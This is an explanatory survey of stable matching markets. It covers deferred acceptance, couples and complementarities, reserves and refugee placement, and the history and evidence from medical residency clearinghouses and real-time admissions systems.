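Having to repeat offers costs a firm nothing if workers are substitutes, because a higher wage for one worker never makes the firm want another less. If workers are complements, it can be expensive. Suppose hospital X gains 10 from employing a surgeon and an anaesthetist together, and nothing from either alone. Hospital Y has one post and gains 7 from filling it with either of them. Wages rise in steps of 1, and both workers want the highest wage but choose X if the offers are equal.

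Y keeps bidding for whichever worker is cheaper, and X keeps matching its bids. Eventually X is offering 5 to each, and both have turned down 5 from Y. Y then offers the surgeon 6, and she rejects X's offer. To win her back, X would have to pay 11 for a pair worth 10, so it gives up on her and has no use for the anaesthetist alone. If X withdraws its offer to the anaesthetist, he has no job, although he turned down 5 from Y to keep that offer. Y is now paying the surgeon 6, so he and Y would both gain from a deal at 5.

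No other method could do better, because this market has no stable outcome. If X employs both workers, their wages total at most 10, so one of them earns 5 or less and would accept 6 from Y. Otherwise, X employs neither, and at least one worker has no job. If Y is paying 2 or more, it would gain by replacing its worker with the jobless one at a wage of 1. If Y is paying less than 2, or has hired nobody, X can outbid it for both workers.

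### Contracts and the file of past offers

In 2005 John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom extended Kelso and Crawford's idea from wages to any terms of employment. A claim in their model is a contract that names an agent, a resource and the terms, such as pay or hours. An agent may rank several contracts with the same hospital. The model also covers some auctions.

The matching procedure for contracts is the cumulative offer process, the version of deferred acceptance that Hirata and Kasuya studied. Any agent not held by a resource offers the best contract they have not yet tried, and the resource chooses again from all the offers it has received. If contracts are substitutes, the resource never goes back to an offer it has rejected, so the process gives the same result as deferred acceptance.

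Strategy-proofness for the agents also requires the law of aggregate demand, under which a resource never accepts fewer contracts when it has more to choose from. The earlier proof that claiming agents cannot gain from a false list relied on the rural hospitals theorem, which can fail if one new claim pushes out two old ones.

### Four roommates

A market that does not have two sides may have no stable matching, even when participants simply rank individuals. In an example from Gale and Shapley, four boys have to share two rooms. α's first choice is β, β's is γ, and γ's is α. All three rank δ last.

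| Rooms | Who would rather share |
|---|---|
| α with δ, β with γ | α and γ |
| β with δ, α with γ | β and α |
| γ with δ, α with β | γ and β |

Whoever shares with δ would rather share with either of the other two, and one of those two ranks him first. δ's own preferences make no difference.

If the boys tried deferred acceptance, α would claim β, β would claim γ, and γ would claim α. Each would hold a claim from a boy he had not claimed himself. In a two-sided market, every held claim is a match because one side makes claims and the other holds them. Here the three held claims form a cycle, so they don't divide the boys into pairs.

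Roth cites a proof by Hernán Abeledo and Garth Isaak that two sides are necessary to guarantee a stable matching. Given a rule for which pairs of agents may match, a stable matching exists whatever the agents' preferences only if the agents divide into two groups and the rule allows matches only between the groups.

### One couple, one single applicant and two hospitals

A two-sided market may also have no stable matching if some applicants are couples looking for jobs in the same place. Klaus and Klijn prove in *Stable Matchings and Preferences of Couples* that a stable matching always exists if the couples' preferences are responsive. Roughly, this means that a couple is better off whenever one partner gets a job they would prefer on their own and the other partner's job stays the same. Couples who want to live near each other often violate this condition, since a better job for one partner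 may be too far from the other's.

Roth gives an example of theirs with only three applicants. Agents 1 and 2 are a couple, and agent 3 is single. Hospitals A and B have one post each. The couple will move only if agent 1 gets A and agent 2 gets B. Agent 3 prefers A to B. A ranks agent 1 above agent 3, and B ranks agent 3 above agent 2. Four matchings give everybody an acceptable result.

| Couple | Agent 3 | Who would break the matching |
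|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nothing | Agent 3 and B, which prefers agent 3 to agent 2 |
| Nothing | A | The couple with A and B, since A prefers agent 1 and B is empty |
| Nothing | B | Agent 3 and A, which is empty |
| Nothing | Nothing | Agent 3 and A, which is empty |

Deferred acceptance cycles here. The couple claims A for agent 1 and B for agent 2. Agent 3 claims A, which keeps agent 1, and then claims B, which drops agent 2. Agent 1 doesn't want A unless agent 2 also has a post, so agent 1 gives it up. A is now empty, although it rejected agent 3, who prefers it to B. If agent 3 claims A again and moves there, B becomes empty. The couple can then claim both posts, since A prefers agent 1 to agent 3, and the cycle repeats.

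Both hospitals in this market rank individual applicants in the ordinary way. The complementarity is in the couple's preferences, and it causes trouble because one partner can give up a post that the hospital would have let them keep.

### How the residency match handles couples

In the 1970s, couples in the American residency match submitted a separate list for each partner and named one partner the "leading member". The match then tried to place the other partner in the same community. Couples often turned down these jobs and found better pairs themselves. Roth argued in 1984 that couples needed to rank pairs of jobs, since a good job for each partner does not always make a good pair.

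The algorithm that Roth and Peranson designed in the 1990s uses lists of pairs. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Applicants wait in a queue. Each in turn works down their list until a hospital holds them, and a couple works down its list of pairs until two posts are available together.
2. An applicant who loses a post goes back into the queue. If that applicant has a partner, the partner gives up their post too.
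3. The partner's post is now vacant, and the hospital may have rejected people for it who would still like to come. The algorithm puts these possible blocking pairs on a list.
4. It takes the pairs on the list one at a time and gives those applicants another chance at the hospital. This may displace others, who join the queue.
5. It stops when the queue is empty and no blocking pair remains.

If there are no couples or other complications, nobody gives up a post in step 2, and the algorithm produces the stable matching that is best for the applicants. With couples, the algorithm may never reach step 5, and it cannot reach it in the market with agents 1, 2 and 3.

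The algorithm can also miss a stable matching that exists. Klaus, Massó and Klijn, in *Some Things Couples always wanted to know about stable matchings*, show that this can happen even when couples have responsive preferences. Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-hard. Drummond, Perrault and Bacchus, in *SAT is an Effective and Complete Method for Solving Stable Matching Problems*, translate the problem into a logical formula, which a standard solver can use to find a stable matching if there is one.

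### Why couples rarely prevent a stable matching

In practice, the residency algorithm almost always succeeds. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that several dozen annual markets had used such algorithms for a decade with only a few failures. Klaus and Klijn's condition, responsive preferences, cannot explain this success, because almost all couples in the American match for psychology internships submitted lists that violated it. On average, the two internships were in the same region in 73 per cent of the pairs on a couple's list.

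Kojima and colleagues attribute the success to the size of the markets. They prove that the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as a market grows, if preference lists stay short relative to the number of hospitals and the number of couples grows much more slowly than the market.

This approach matches the single applicants first and then adds couples one at a time. A couple may displace some single applicants, who claim other posts and may displace others in turn. The chain of rejections causes trouble only if it reaches a post held by someone in a couple. When there are few couples and many vacancies, the chain usually ends before reaching such a post. In the psychology match, about 17 per cent of programs had unfilled posts even though there were more applicants than posts.

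From 1999 to 2007, the psychology match had an average of 19 couples and about 3,000 single applicants a year. Adding the couples one by one produced a stable matching in six of the nine years. In the other three, Kojima and colleagues tried adding the couples in 1,000 different orders, and each time an applicant displaced a member of a couple. A variant of the residency algorithm, which can correct for such displacements, found a stable matching in all nine years. Only about 63 single applicants a year got a lower choice because of the couples.

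This explanation is harder to apply to the residency match, because the theorem assumes that couples' share of applicants shrinks towards zero, and couples made up 4.4 per cent of applicants there between 1992 and 2009. Better evidence comes from Roth and Peranson, who tried several algorithms on the match's lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995 and found a stable matching with each one.

### Families that do not fit

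Rejections can also reverse when nobody cares who else a resource takes, because agents may need different amounts of space. *Priority Blockers* (Ehlers and Yenmez, 2026) gives an example based on the records of HIAS, an American refugee agency. A locality in Los Angeles has room for three children and three adults. Family 1, a couple, has the highest priority. Family 2 has three children and two adults, and family 3 is a parent with one child. Once the couple has a place, family 2 no longer fits, but family 3 does.

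A locality using what Ehlers and Yenmez call cutoff choice stops at the first family that does not fit, which respects every priority but leaves room unused. A locality using greedy choice skips that family and takes any later ones that fit. Suppose family 3 would also accept another town, while the other two families want only Los Angeles. If family 2 claims first and the locality uses greedy choice, the claims proceed as follows.

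| Claim | Los Angeles chooses | The other town chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Family 2 claims Los Angeles | 2 | – |
| Family 3 claims Los Angeles | 2, since there is no room for a fourth child | – |
| Family 3 claims the other town | 2 | 3 |
| Family 1 claims Los Angeles | 1 and 3 | 3 |

When family 1 arrives, Los Angeles drops family 2 and has room for family 3, which it had rejected. Ordinary deferred acceptance would have discarded family 3's claim and left the family in the other town. Ehlers and Yenmez instead use the cumulative offer process and add a step in which a family that ends with several offers chooses the one it likes best, so family 3 chooses Los Angeles.

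With greedy choice, this procedure never leaves a family worse off than any matching that respects all the priorities. Suppose a matching of that kind places a family in Los Angeles. Suppose also that no family has yet moved past its place in that matching, so everyone who has claimed Los Angeles likes it at least as much as their own place. Then the matching must also place every claimant with higher priority than this family in Los Angeles, or they would have justified envy. They all fit there together with the family, so greedy choice accepts it. So no family ever has to move past its place in that matching.

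Ehlers and Yenmez simulated the procedure for the 329 families and 20 localities in the HIAS records for 2017, with separate limits on children, adults and seniors. They compared it with cutoff choice and with Knapsack Deferred Acceptance, a rule that David Delacrétaz and colleagues designed for refugee resettlement.

| | Cutoff | Knapsack | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families placed | 76.1% | 79.9% | 90.6% |
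| Average choice, counting no place as 21st | 8.3 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Families who would fit in a locality they prefer | 50.5% | 48.2% | 11.8% |
| Families with a priority complaint, by the Knapsack rule's standard | 0% | 0% | 51.8% |

The records do not include the families' preferences, so Ehlers and Yenmez generated them in four ways. Depending on the method, 19 to 33 per cent of families did better under the greedy rule than under the Knapsack rule, and none did worse. But 21 to 83 per cent had a priority complaint. Both the gains and the complaints peaked when families wanted the same places. Many of these complaints may be hard to act on, because when a locality skips a family, removing the lower-priority families it has chosen would not make enough room.

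The greedy rule also gives some families a reason to lie about their preferences. A family can list a locality it doesn't want, displace someone there, and trigger a claim that restores its own offer elsewhere. Ehlers and Yenmez found a profitable false list in 16 of 400 simulated markets, but their search was limited, so the true number may be higher.

If the only limit is the total number of people, a planner can remove this problem by ranking families from smallest to largest. When one family does not fit, no later family fits either, so a locality never skips one family to take a later one. In the simulations with a single limit, this order placed 3.1 per cent more families than ranking them by employment prospects. But it placed an average of 6.5 fewer families with five or more members, and predicted employment fell by 3.6 per cent.

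An apartment that can house either agents 1 and 2 together or agent 3 alone shows the effect of the priority order most clearly.

- If the order is 1, 2, 3, both the substitutes condition and the law of aggregate demand hold.
- If the order is 1, 3, 2, the apartment takes agent 3 over agent 2. When agent 1 arrives, agent 3 has to leave, and the apartment wants agent 2 back.
- If the order is 3, 1, 2, rejections never reverse, but agent 3's arrival pushes out two agents and so violates the law of aggregate demand.

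Ehlers and Yenmez show which limits never break the procedure, whatever the priority order. Whenever one permitted group is smaller than another, it must be possible to add some member of the larger group to the smaller one and still have a permitted group. Ordinary capacities meet this condition, as does a school with 100 seats and a cap of 40 on students from one district. The apartment does not meet it because neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can join agent 3.

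### Seats reserved for more than one group

Many schools reserve seats for particular groups, and a student may belong to more than one. Some Chilean schools reserve seats for disadvantaged students and for students with strong academic records, and rank the two groups by different criteria. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) shows with a small example why it matters which reserve the school fills first.

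A school has one seat for disadvantaged students and one for students who qualify on academic grounds. Student 1 qualifies for both seats and has the highest priority for each. Student 2 qualifies only for the first seat, and student 3 only for the second.

| Seat filled first | Disadvantaged seat | Academic seat | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 1 | 3 |

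If the disadvantaged seat is filled first, student 1 takes it, which shuts out the student who is only disadvantaged. More generally, for a fixed group of applicants and two reserves, filling one reserve first never reduces access to reserved seats for students who qualify only for the other.

The order in which students try for seats can also give reserved seats to students they were not meant for. Chile's system treats each kind of seat as a separate small school, and most students try for the academic seats before those for disadvantaged students. To avoid leaving seats empty, the system also lets students take reserved seats they do not qualify for. A disadvantaged student with strong grades may therefore get an academic seat, while a student who qualifies only for that seat gets one meant for disadvantaged students. If the two swapped, both would hold seats they qualify for, and the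 school would admit the same students.

Doğan and colleagues reconstructed all of the nearly 3.8 million assignments from 2017 to 2025. Counting each program once per year, they found 127 cases with both reserves. In 25 of these, the school could have filled more reserved seats, 285 in total, with students who qualified for them. Nearly all of these failures affected only which seats the admitted students held. Reversing the order of the two reserves would have raised the failures to 104 cases and 962 seats, and many would also have affected who got in.

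Their alternative looks ahead before it commits a student to a seat. Suppose only students 1 and 2 apply, and the school fills the disadvantaged seat first. Giving it to student 1 would leave nobody for the academic seat, so the rule gives it to student 2 and puts student 1 in the academic seat. In general, it puts a student in a reserved seat only if the school can still fill as many reserved seats as possible. The rule meets the substitutes condition, so deferred acceptance works with it and remains strategy-proof. (Chile gives priority to siblings across grades, and there the guarantee holds only within each grade.)

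If Chile had used this rule and kept the academic seats first, only 89 applicants over the nine years would have received a different program. The choice of order would have affected 1,185. Among those who qualified for only one reserve, more than 81 per cent did better when the other reserve came first. Few Chilean students are now affected, because only three programs have had both reserves since 2023.

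Noda and Yago (2026), in *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions*, find the same pattern when schools rank all applicants by two criteria, such as exam scores and athletic ability. Students who do well on both tend to get in under the first criterion. The places for the later criterion can then go to students who stand out only on that measure, so it has more influence on the class as a whole. With three or more criteria, this can fail when two criteria swap order and another comes after them. Rejection chains can also reverse the effect. A student rejected by the school under the new order may displace someone elsewhere, who then applies to the school and changes its choices. In a large market, such chains rarely return to the school where they began.

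This may surprise planners who put the most important criterion first. In Osaka, schools can already use their own criteria for applicants near the cutoff. From 2028, they may use them in the first stage of selection, for up to half of their places. Noda and Yago's result implies that moving a criterion earlier, with nothing else changed, weakens its influence or leaves it unchanged. But Osaka is also changing how many places these criteria can fill and which students they cover, so their overall influence could grow.

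## Do allocation rules that ignore stability fail in practice?

A blocking pair has a reason to make a private deal but may not make one. The best evidence comes from the markets for newly graduated doctors in the United States and Britain, which have used stable rules, unstable rules and no clearinghouse. Most of the unstable rules there failed, typically because doctors and hospitals agreed on jobs before the match. But a few lasted, and some stable rules have failed in other markets.

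### Hiring two years ahead

American hospitals introduced internships, the forerunners of today's residencies, around 1900. There were more posts than graduates, so hospitals tried to make their offers a little earlier than their rivals did. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) reports that hospitals were filling most posts around Christmas of the final year of medical school by 1939, and two years before the job began by 1944. Hospitals had to choose students without seeing their later grades, and students had to choose a career before they had tried much medicine.

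Hospitals would all have preferred to hire later, but each gained by hiring before the others. Appeals for restraint achieved little. In 1926 the Presbyterian Hospital in New York promised to wait until April, but soon gave up. New York City's medical schools agreed to withhold letters of recommendation until the end of the third year, then found that hospitals in two neighboring cities were filling all their posts before then. A national agreement among medical schools, which had nothing to gain from early hiring, finally worked. From 1945 the schools released no transcripts or references before a set date, and few hospitals wanted to hire students they knew nothing about.

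### Offers that expired at once

Hospitals now made their offers at about the same time, which caused a different problem. Students on the waiting list of a hospital they preferred waited until the deadline to answer the offers they already had. If they then turned an offer down, the hospital that had made it often found that its next candidates had accepted positions elsewhere.

Hospitals responded by pressing for faster answers. Students had ten days to reply in 1945 and about a week in 1946. For 1949, the medical schools proposed that hospitals send their offers by telegram at 12:01 a.m. and wait until noon for replies. The American Hospital Association thought even 12 hours was too long, and the final agreement required no waiting period. The 1950 rules restored the 12-hour wait and banned telephone calls until it ended.

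Shorter deadlines could not solve the problem, because each student's best answer depended on what other students did with their offers. A clearinghouse avoids the wait because it has everybody's rankings from the start.

### The rule that students rejected

The medical associations tested a clearinghouse in 1950–51. Each hospital sorted its applicants into numbered groups, with as many students in the first group as it had posts. The rule first matched students and hospitals that ranked each other first. It then matched students with their first choice if that hospital had put them in its second group, before considering students' second choices.

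In Roth's example, a student's second-choice hospital ranks him first, but its only post goes to another student who listed it first. He gets his third choice, though he would have got the post immediately if he had listed the hospital first. He and the hospital form a blocking pair, so this rule was unstable as well as risky for students who ranked hospitals honestly.

Student representatives objected, and the organizers replaced the rule before the first real match in 1952. They considered the change so minor that they did not publicize the details. Roth proved in 1984 that the new rule always gives the same stable matching as deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers. Gale and Shapley had not known about the medical match. Gale first heard of it in 1976, from a physician at one of his talks.

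The published accounts also misled Peranson, who later redesigned the match with Roth. In 1972 he noticed the flaws in the discarded rule and independently worked out deferred acceptance the night before a seminar. He then learned that the match already used it, as Roth recounts.

Participation in the match was voluntary, but more than 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals took part in its early years. In the first year, 5,681 students competed for 10,414 posts, and 98 per cent of them got one. Almost any rule would have placed most students, because there were nearly two posts for each. Participation remained high until the 1970s, when couples began to find jobs outside the match. In 1998 the match switched to a version in which applicants propose to hospitals, which changed few results.

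This history fits the idea that the match lasted because it was stable, but one successful clearinghouse is not enough to tell whether stability mattered or whether any clearinghouse would have worked.

### Eight British schemes

By the late 1960s British hospitals were hiring medical students a year and a half before graduation. A Royal Commission pointed to the American example, but the published accounts did not explain how the American rule worked, so each region devised its own. Roth's *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (1991) compares the seven schemes he could get precise descriptions of. His Nobel lecture adds an eighth, Sheffield's. Students in these schemes applied to work for consultants, the senior doctors who supervised the posts.

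| Scheme | Rule | Stable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | Deferred acceptance, consultants make offers | Yes | Still in use in 1991 |
| Cardiff, from about 1971 | Deferred acceptance, students make claims | Yes | Still in use in 1991 |
| Newcastle, from 1967 | Lowest product of the two ranks goes first | No | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Birmingham, from 1966 | Lowest product of the two ranks goes first | No | Failed twice, then abandoned around 1981 |
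| Edinburgh, from 1967 | Consultants' first choices go first, then their second choices | No | Replaced in 1969 |
| Sheffield | – | No | Abandoned |
| London Hospital, from 1973 | Highest total score | No | Still in use in 1991 |
| Cambridge, from 1978 | Highest total score | No | Still in use in 1991 |

Both stable rules survived, but only two of the six unstable ones did. The count alone is weak evidence, because even if stability had made no difference, both stable rules would have been among the four survivors about one time in five. How the unstable rules failed is more informative.

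### How private deals took over

Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the rankings that a student and a consultant gave each other, and matched pairs with lower products first. A student and a consultant who ranked each other third scored 9. If the consultant's sixth choice ranked him first, that pair scored 6 and was matched first. In Roth's example, the student then goes to her own sixth choice, so she and the consultant both prefer each other to their matches.

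A consultant and a student could guarantee their match by agreeing beforehand to list each other first, since the product of their rankings would then be 1, the best possible score. Each such deal made honesty riskier for the others. Suppose a consultant and a student rank each other fourth, and everyone they prefer has made a deal with someone else. They are now the best available to each other, but their score is 4 × 4 = 16. If the consultant's fifteenth choice lists him first, that pair scores 15 and the rule matches them instead.

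Shortly before Newcastle abandoned its scheme, up to 80 per cent of the preference lists contained only a first choice, evidently because students and consultants had already agreed on the jobs. Participation was compulsory, so they could not undo the match afterwards with a couple of telephone calls, but the authorities could not prevent them from making deals beforehand.

A stable rule gives two parties less reason to make a deal before the match, because if everyone ranks truthfully, at least one of them will do as well or better by waiting.

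Roth does not conclude that a clearinghouse must remove every opportunity for gain. British graduates needed two posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, so even in a stable matching, several students and consultants might all have gained by exchanging jobs among themselves. The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes lasted anyway, probably because such groups are much harder to find and organize than pairs.

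### Why two unstable rules lasted

The London Hospital gave 20 points for a first choice, 14 for a second, 9 for a third and 5 for a fourth, and looked for the matching with the highest total. Sometimes this separated a student and a consultant who ranked each other first. In an example with three students and three consultants, a matching that keeps such a pair together scores 98 points, and one that separates them scores 108. The rule is therefore unstable, but it makes private deals less reliable because listing each other first does not guarantee a match.

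The London and Cambridge schemes also each served a single small medical school, where people knew one another. One organizer told Roth that turning down an assigned post would be "considered pretty bad form". About 70 per cent of matches in that organizer's scheme joined mutual first choices, which may mean that participants had adapted their lists or made arrangements beforehand. The London scheme may have been weakening, since Roth (1996), in *The National Residency Matching Program as a Labor Market*, includes it among the markets where early deals had resumed.

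The failures might have had causes other than instability. Newcastle's postgraduate dean blamed a shortage of students. The region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, so outlying hospitals hurried to secure the students they could. But Cardiff also regularly had more posts than graduates, and its stable rule lasted. Edinburgh is a useful comparison because an unstable rule failed there and a stable one succeeded. Even so, the regions differed in size, local customs and links with neighboring markets, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rule.

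### A laboratory test

In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth tested the Newcastle rule against deferred acceptance in a laboratory, where they could keep everything else the same. Each session had six firms and six workers, half of them more desirable than the rest. Participants earned about $15 if they matched with a desirable partner, about $5 if they matched with another partner, and nothing if they stayed unmatched.

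Each market had three periods. A match in the first period cost each partner $2, a match in the second cost $1, and a match in the third was free. Firms could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited until the third period risked going unmatched.

The participants first played ten markets without a clearinghouse, then fifteen in which a computer matched everyone still available in the third period. Three sessions used the Newcastle rule and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions.

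| Average per market | Newcastle rule | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of early matches, last five markets without a clearinghouse | $7.34 | $8.14 |
| Cost of early matches, last five markets with a clearinghouse | $6.14 | $1.74 |
| Matches between a desirable and a less desirable partner, with a clearinghouse | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Blocking pairs, last five markets | 3 | 1 |

Deferred acceptance removed most of the early matching, while the Newcastle rule removed little. The change was gradual. Desirable firms and workers kept trying to match early after the clearinghouse opened, but some failed and had to use it. Under deferred acceptance, they usually got a desirable partner and became more willing to wait, workers sooner than firms. From the twentieth market on, desirable workers refused every first-period offer under deferred acceptance but still accepted at least a third under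 the Newcastle rule.

The result depended on how much participants lost from a bad match. In other sessions, desirable participants earned $5 less from matching with each other, so they lost about $5 instead of $10 if they ended up with a less desirable partner. In these sessions, both rules reduced early matching immediately, with little change afterwards. An unstable rule may therefore last if its matches are not bad enough to make a private deal worthwhile. The main comparison had only three sessions for each rule, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the experiment shows that the choice of rule can cause the difference seen in Britain.

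Stable rules can fail too. Vancouver law firms left a stable match in 1995, though firms in Ontario and Alberta stayed. American periodontists left one in 1997. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring Practices* (Niederle and Roth, 2007) reports that gastroenterologists used a match from 1986 until they abandoned it in the late 1990s. Still, Roth counted only one failure among about 30 stable matches for medical specialties. Like Edinburgh, American osteopaths dropped an unstable rule that had failed and adopted a stable one that worked.

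### Does the match hold down pay?

A clearinghouse that lasts may still be bad for some of the people in it. In 2002 three former residents sued, claiming that hospitals were violating antitrust law by using the match to hold down pay. They wanted to represent all former residents and to sue every hospital that employed residents. Defending the case would have been expensive, and the hospitals turned to Congress. Roth points out that nearly every member of Congress has a hospital in their district.

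Congress passed a law in 2004 declaring the match pro-competitive and confirming that antitrust law does not forbid running or joining a match. One reason it gave was that, before the match existed, students faced pressure to commit too early. A federal court later dismissed the suit, so no trial tested the claim about pay.

Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin made an economic case for that claim in 2006. In their model, each hospital has one post and must offer the same salary to whoever fills it. If it raises the salary to attract a particular doctor, it may end up paying the higher salary to somebody else. This weakens competition for individual doctors and can push pay down.

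Fuhito Kojima replied that the result does not follow when a hospital can hire more than one doctor. Muriel Niederle showed that it does not follow either when unfilled posts can move from one program to another, as they can in the residency match. These replies show that a match need not lower pay, but not that the actual match has no such effect. Niederle and Roth had compared medical specialties with and without a match in 2003 and found no difference in pay. That is more direct evidence, but it cannot show what new residents would earn without a match, since nearly all of them go through one. (Roth also has a stake in this dispute as a designer of the current match.)

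The match may not be the reason hospitals offer every doctor the same salary. Roth notes in his history that in the early years of the match, hospitals customarily set pay in advance and did not negotiate with individual candidates. Vincent Crawford has proposed adapting the procedure with rising wages so that hospitals in a clearinghouse could offer different salaries to different doctors. Stability would then be a stricter test, because a doctor and a hospital that do not form a blocking pair at the advertised salary might form one if they could agree on a different salary.

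### The stage before the match

A stable rule governs only the people and posts it covers. In Britain, a government working group found in 1987 that districts outside the regional schemes were advertising posts early to recruit before the schemes did, sometimes 18 months before the job began. Roth suggested replacing the regional schemes with one national match based on a stable procedure.

The American match already covers almost the whole country. In 2026 it offered 44,344 posts, up 2.6 per cent from the previous year, and 53,373 applicants registered, according to *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) from the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match. The algorithm filled 93.5 per cent of the posts, and nearly all the others went into a second round for unmatched applicants. Among final-year students at American medical schools, 93.5 per cent of M.D.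 students and 93.2 per cent of D.O. (osteopathic) students got a post, as Fierce Healthcare's *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports. The posts belonged to 6,809 separate program tracks, according to NRMP's *November 2026 Illuminator Newsletter* (2026).

Before the match, applicants must still apply to these programs one by one and attend interviews. Electronic forms have made it easy to apply to dozens, and Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, argues that this has moved the congestion from job offers to applications and interviews. The algorithm cannot correct mistakes made at this stage. If a program overlooks a suitable applicant among hundreds and never interviews her, the two are unlikely to rank each other. The final matching can then be stable for the submitted lists even though the two would have preferred each other had they met.

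Two lawsuits in 2026 concern this earlier stage. In one, a doctor accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges of monopolizing residency applications through its electronic service and overcharging applicants. According to her complaint, the service collects about $120 million a year from some 64,000 applicants, or roughly $1,900 each. She paid $1,691 for 81 applications. She also alleges that the association bought a stake in Thalamus, a software company, to stop it from becoming a serious competitor.

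Thalamus brought the other suit in July against the rival application service Liaison International and a doctor who helped launch Liaison's product. Thalamus alleges unfair competition and says the doctor broke a confidentiality agreement she had signed when evaluating its software. Both suits concern the market for application services, not the rule that matches doctors to hospitals.

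## What happens when claims are made in real time?

A clearinghouse that has everyone's rankings can run deferred acceptance in seconds. In some markets, participants instead carry out each step themselves, deciding on claims and offers as they come up, so they don't need a full ranking at the start. The order of the steps still doesn't affect the result, as long as rankings stay fixed and the procedure runs to the end. In practice, a deadline often stops it early, and people may change their rankings.

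### Deferred acceptance by telephone

From the early 1970s to the late 1990s, American clinical psychologists found their internships by telephone. Roth and Xing (1997), in *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing*, describe the rules of the early 1990s, when about 500 sites offered just over 2,000 posts a year. On the second Monday in February, employers could make offers from 9:00 to 16:00. A student could accept, reject or hold an offer, but could hold only one at a time. Employers had to leave held offers open until 16:00. When a student rejected an offer, the employer could call the next candidate on its list. At 16:00 any offer not yet accepted lapsed, and employers with posts left could then demand quick answers.

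Apart from the deadline, this is Gale and Shapley's procedure with the employers making the offers. Without a deadline, it would produce the same stable matching as a computer running the procedure. To find out how long that would take, Roth and Xing simulated a market with 200 students and 50 employers with four posts each. Every student ranked 20 employers at random. Each offer took five minutes, and each call to reject one took a minute. The procedure took 18 hours and 18 minutes on average, and the slowest of the 100 runs took more than 39 hours.

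| Hour | New offers in that hour | Students who have had any offer | Students who have had the offer they will end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 400 | 178 | 86 |
| 2nd | 132 | 191 | 116 |
| 3rd | 70 | 195 | 133 |
| 5th | 33 | 197 | 152 |
| 7th | 21 | 198 | 163 |

In the first hour many employers are on the telephone at once. Soon nearly all of them have offers out for all four posts and can do nothing until a student rejects one. There are as many posts as students, so when only two students are still without an offer, at most two posts are free and at most two calls can be in progress. Everyone else waits while one rejection leads to the next. After the eighth hour there was usually one call at a time, with an average of 137 offers still to come. Extra telephones help only at the start, so the procedure took almost nine hours on average even when employers could make any number of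 calls at once.

When the simulated market closed after seven hours, an average of fewer than two employers and about 17 students could be part of a blocking pair. The harm fell heavily on a few people, and nobody knew in advance who they would be. If a candidate rejected an employer at 15:55, almost everyone else was about to accept another offer. About 22 students had no offer after the first hour, and one or two of them still had none at the close.

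These risks changed how people behaved. In 1993 Roth and Xing spent selection day with a program that had five posts and a list of 20 acceptable candidates. Its directors did not want to make offers to students who might keep them waiting until the afternoon. They called candidates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12, the last three of whom had said they would accept at once. While candidate 1 was still considering the offer, candidate 8 rang to say that the program was now her first choice. When candidate 1 declined, the directors made the next offer to candidate 8, ahead of candidate 4. Candidate 2 also declined, and candidate 10 took the last post at 9:21. The program ended with its 3rd, 5th, 8th, 10th and 12th choices, and the directors never found out whether candidate 4 would have come. If a computer had run the procedure to the end, they could have made candidate 4 an offer without risk, since a rejection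 would have sent the offer on to the next person.

Small departures from the rules made outcomes much worse. In one set of simulations, students with two offers next to each other on their lists waited until the deadline to choose between them. Only about 24 students per market did this, but no employer made an offer between the fourth hour and the seventh, and 78 students could take part in blocking pairs. The number who got their first choice fell from 41 to 24, compared with 51 without a deadline. Agreement among employers also slowed the market, because they all rang the same students first. When employers had identical rankings, 48 of the 50 employers and 151 of the 200 students could take part in blocking pairs after the close.

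A longer market would not necessarily have helped. If a rejection and a new offer together take six minutes, a seven-hour day has room for 70 consecutive offers for one post. The market had once lasted five days, but people cannot sit by the telephone for a week, so each rejection and new offer may take longer. If they take more than half an hour, five seven-hour days have room for fewer than 70 offers. Roth and Xing therefore measure a market's effective length by how many offers can follow one another, rather than by its duration. In 1998 the psychologists replaced the telephone day with a computerized match that used Roth and Peranson's algorithm.

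### University admissions against the clock

Computers make each turn much faster, and several education systems now let applicants see where they stand and react. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu, 2025) compares four of these systems, which appear below with the psychologists' market.

| System | Time allowed | Who may revise | What participants see | How it ends |
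|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologists | 7 hours | Students may swap a held offer for a better one | Only the calls they take part in | Students accept what they hold |
| Inner Mongolia, universities | 11 hours | Any student, even one who has a place for now | Cutoffs every hour, own rank at any time | The latest choices count |
| Brazil, universities | 5 days | Applicants may change their choices | Cutoffs | The latest choices count |
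| Germany, universities | 31 days, then 3 more | Students may keep several offers or give some up | Own rank at each university they applied to | A computer completes the match |
| Wake County, North Carolina, schools | 2 weeks | Families may change their choices | Number of first-choice applicants at each school | Immediate acceptance |

A cutoff is the lowest score among the students who currently have a place at a university. Applicants can use the cutoffs to see which universities would take them at that moment.

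Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, has used its real-time university admissions system since 2006. Students apply to one university at a time and rank up to six programs within it. National examination scores decide priority at every university. Students can check at any time whether they are within the university's quota and where they rank, and every hour the system publishes all the cutoffs and applicants. The highest-scoring students have to stop applying first. Those in the next 30-point band get another hour, and so on down to the lowest band.

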